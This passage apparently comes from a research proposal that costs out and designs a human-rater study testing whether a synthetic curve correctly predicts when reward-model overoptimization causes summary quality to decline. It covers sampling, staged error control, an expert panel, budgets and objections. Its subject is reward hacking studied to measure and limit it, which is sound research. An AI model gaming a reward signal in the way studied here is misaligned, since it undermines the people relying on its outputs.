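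Their results are also a reason not to send human raters mostly the prompts on which a model judge is unsure, although doing so is efficient when the budget is fixed. If a confident judge could be wrong, a rare label on one of its confident prompts gets a very large weight, so every stake must stay small in case such a label turns up. In their experiments, this sampling method needed more labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. The protocol therefore draws its prompts at random.

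The three stages also share one error rate. *AnyRank* (2026), a method for ranking robot policies, passes one comparison's unused error allowance on to others. A simple version of this is enough when the tests run in a fixed order. Each stage can use the full 5%, provided the researcher claims a confirmation only if every earlier stage confirmed its prediction. The chance of any false confirmation then stays at 5%.

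### A second panel with more time

A general rater who spends three minutes on a comparison may miss the decline the study is designed to find, so a second panel spends ten minutes on each of 160 stage-one comparisons. Professional editors would be suitable for summaries. At $25 per judgment, the second panel adds $4,000 and gives a 97% chance of detecting a true 15-point decline. For a task that takes an expert half an hour per comparison, the same panel would cost about $11,600.

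If both panels see the decline, the general raters' verdicts in stage two are easier to trust. If only the experts see it, the general raters are probably overlooking errors, and the researcher should have experts judge the rest of the study, scaled down if the budget requires it. If neither panel sees it, the synthetic curve probably falls too early. The panel is too small to measure the problem if general raters overlook only some of the errors. With 160 expert judgments and 480 general ones, the difference between the panels has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so the study would reliably detect only a gap of about 15 points or more.

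### The budget

The table compares the cost of the protocol with that of the other studies costed so far, at $2.50 and $25 per judgment. If the peak gain is 5 points instead of 15, every margin is a third as large and every sample must be nine times as large.

| Goal | Judgments, 15-point peak gain | Cost | Judgments, 5-point peak gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a decline | 117 | $290 to $2,900 | 1,050 | $2,600 to $26,000 |
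| Test a fixed prediction at 2d* | 310 | $780 to $7,800 | 2,800 | $7,000 to $70,000 |
| Run all three stages, at most | 4,140 | $10,000 to $104,000 | 37,300 | $93,000 to $930,000 |
| Tell the two formulas apart | 9,500 | $24,000 to $240,000 | 85,500 | $214,000 to $2.1 million |
| Trace β over three reward-model sizes | 30,000 | $75,000 to $750,000 | 270,000 | $675,000 to $6.8 million |
| Locate the peak within 20% without a formula | 146,000 | $365,000 to $3.7 million | 1.3 million | $3.3 million to $33 million |

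The first two rows apply to judgments added to a larger study. A standalone study to detect a decline would cost about $5,200 with general raters and $9,100 with specialists, including the researcher's time. The protocol row is a maximum. If all the predictions hold, the three stages need about 2,400 judgments on average.

A 5-point peak gain would require more training runs as well as more ratings. Variation between runs doesn't shrink with the gain, so keeping the same relative precision would take 36 runs per proxy instead of four. Rater drift would also be three times as large relative to the curve. It is cheaper to look for a setting with a large gain. Small language models are a good choice for this too, since they gain more from optimization. A pilot of 200 judgments at the predicted peak would usually distinguish a 15-point gain from a 5-point one.

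### Objections

A correct formula could fail the test if the conversion from gold rewards to win rates is wrong. The predicted win rate of 59.2% depends on the scale factor, and human preferences may respond to quality differences more or less strongly than the existing comparisons suggest. If the scale factor is 20% too low, the true win rate at 2d* is 61%. That is still within the tolerance, but the chance of confirming the prediction falls from 90% to about 63%.

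Testing a ratio removes the scale factor. Whatever the scale, the gain at 2d* is 61% of the gain at d* under the logarithmic form and zero under the quadratic form. Distinguishing these ratios takes about 810 judgments against the starting model, split between the two checkpoints, instead of 310. Stages one and three depend less on the conversion because they mainly test directions.

Another limitation is that results from Reddit summaries, which are short and need no specialist raters, may not carry over to other tasks. Some evidence suggests that the shape of the curve is not peculiar to one setting. Gao and colleagues saw visually similar results with web-search answers, and Rafailov and colleagues found similar trends on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and with a different family of language models. But all of these results come from model judges, so repeating the first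 two stages with human raters on a second task would be a better use of money than a larger sample of summaries. It would take at most 1,770 judgments, or about $4,400 with general raters if each judgment takes as long as one for a summary.

The second task may need more than that. In Lee's data, 41% of comparisons between code-writing models had margins within 10 points, compared with 14% for image generators. If there is also less room to improve on the starting model in code, both stages would need larger samples. Checking a program also takes longer than reading a summary.

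The hardest objection to answer is that the synthetic coefficients may not transfer to human raters. Stage two tests the formula and these coefficients together, so a failure would show only that the synthetic curve gives wrong answers when used unchanged. That is what a developer who plans to use the curve unchanged needs to know. To learn which part failed, the researcher would have to run the 9,500-judgment test, which estimates the coefficients from the human ratings.

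Choi and colleagues provide mildly encouraging evidence on transfer. They estimated the coefficients of their gain curve on one collection of human ratings and applied them to another. In all three transfers they tried, the borrowed coefficients predicted better than assuming no gain. Mixing in an estimate from 30% of the new collection's items reduced the error further, from 0.044 to 0.026 in the transfer from summaries to translations. Their tests went only as far as 0.10 nats and transferred coefficients between groups of human raters, not from a model to people. The results suggest keeping the synthetic coefficients as a starting point after a failed stage two and updating them with the human judgments already collected at d*, 2d* and 2.7d*.
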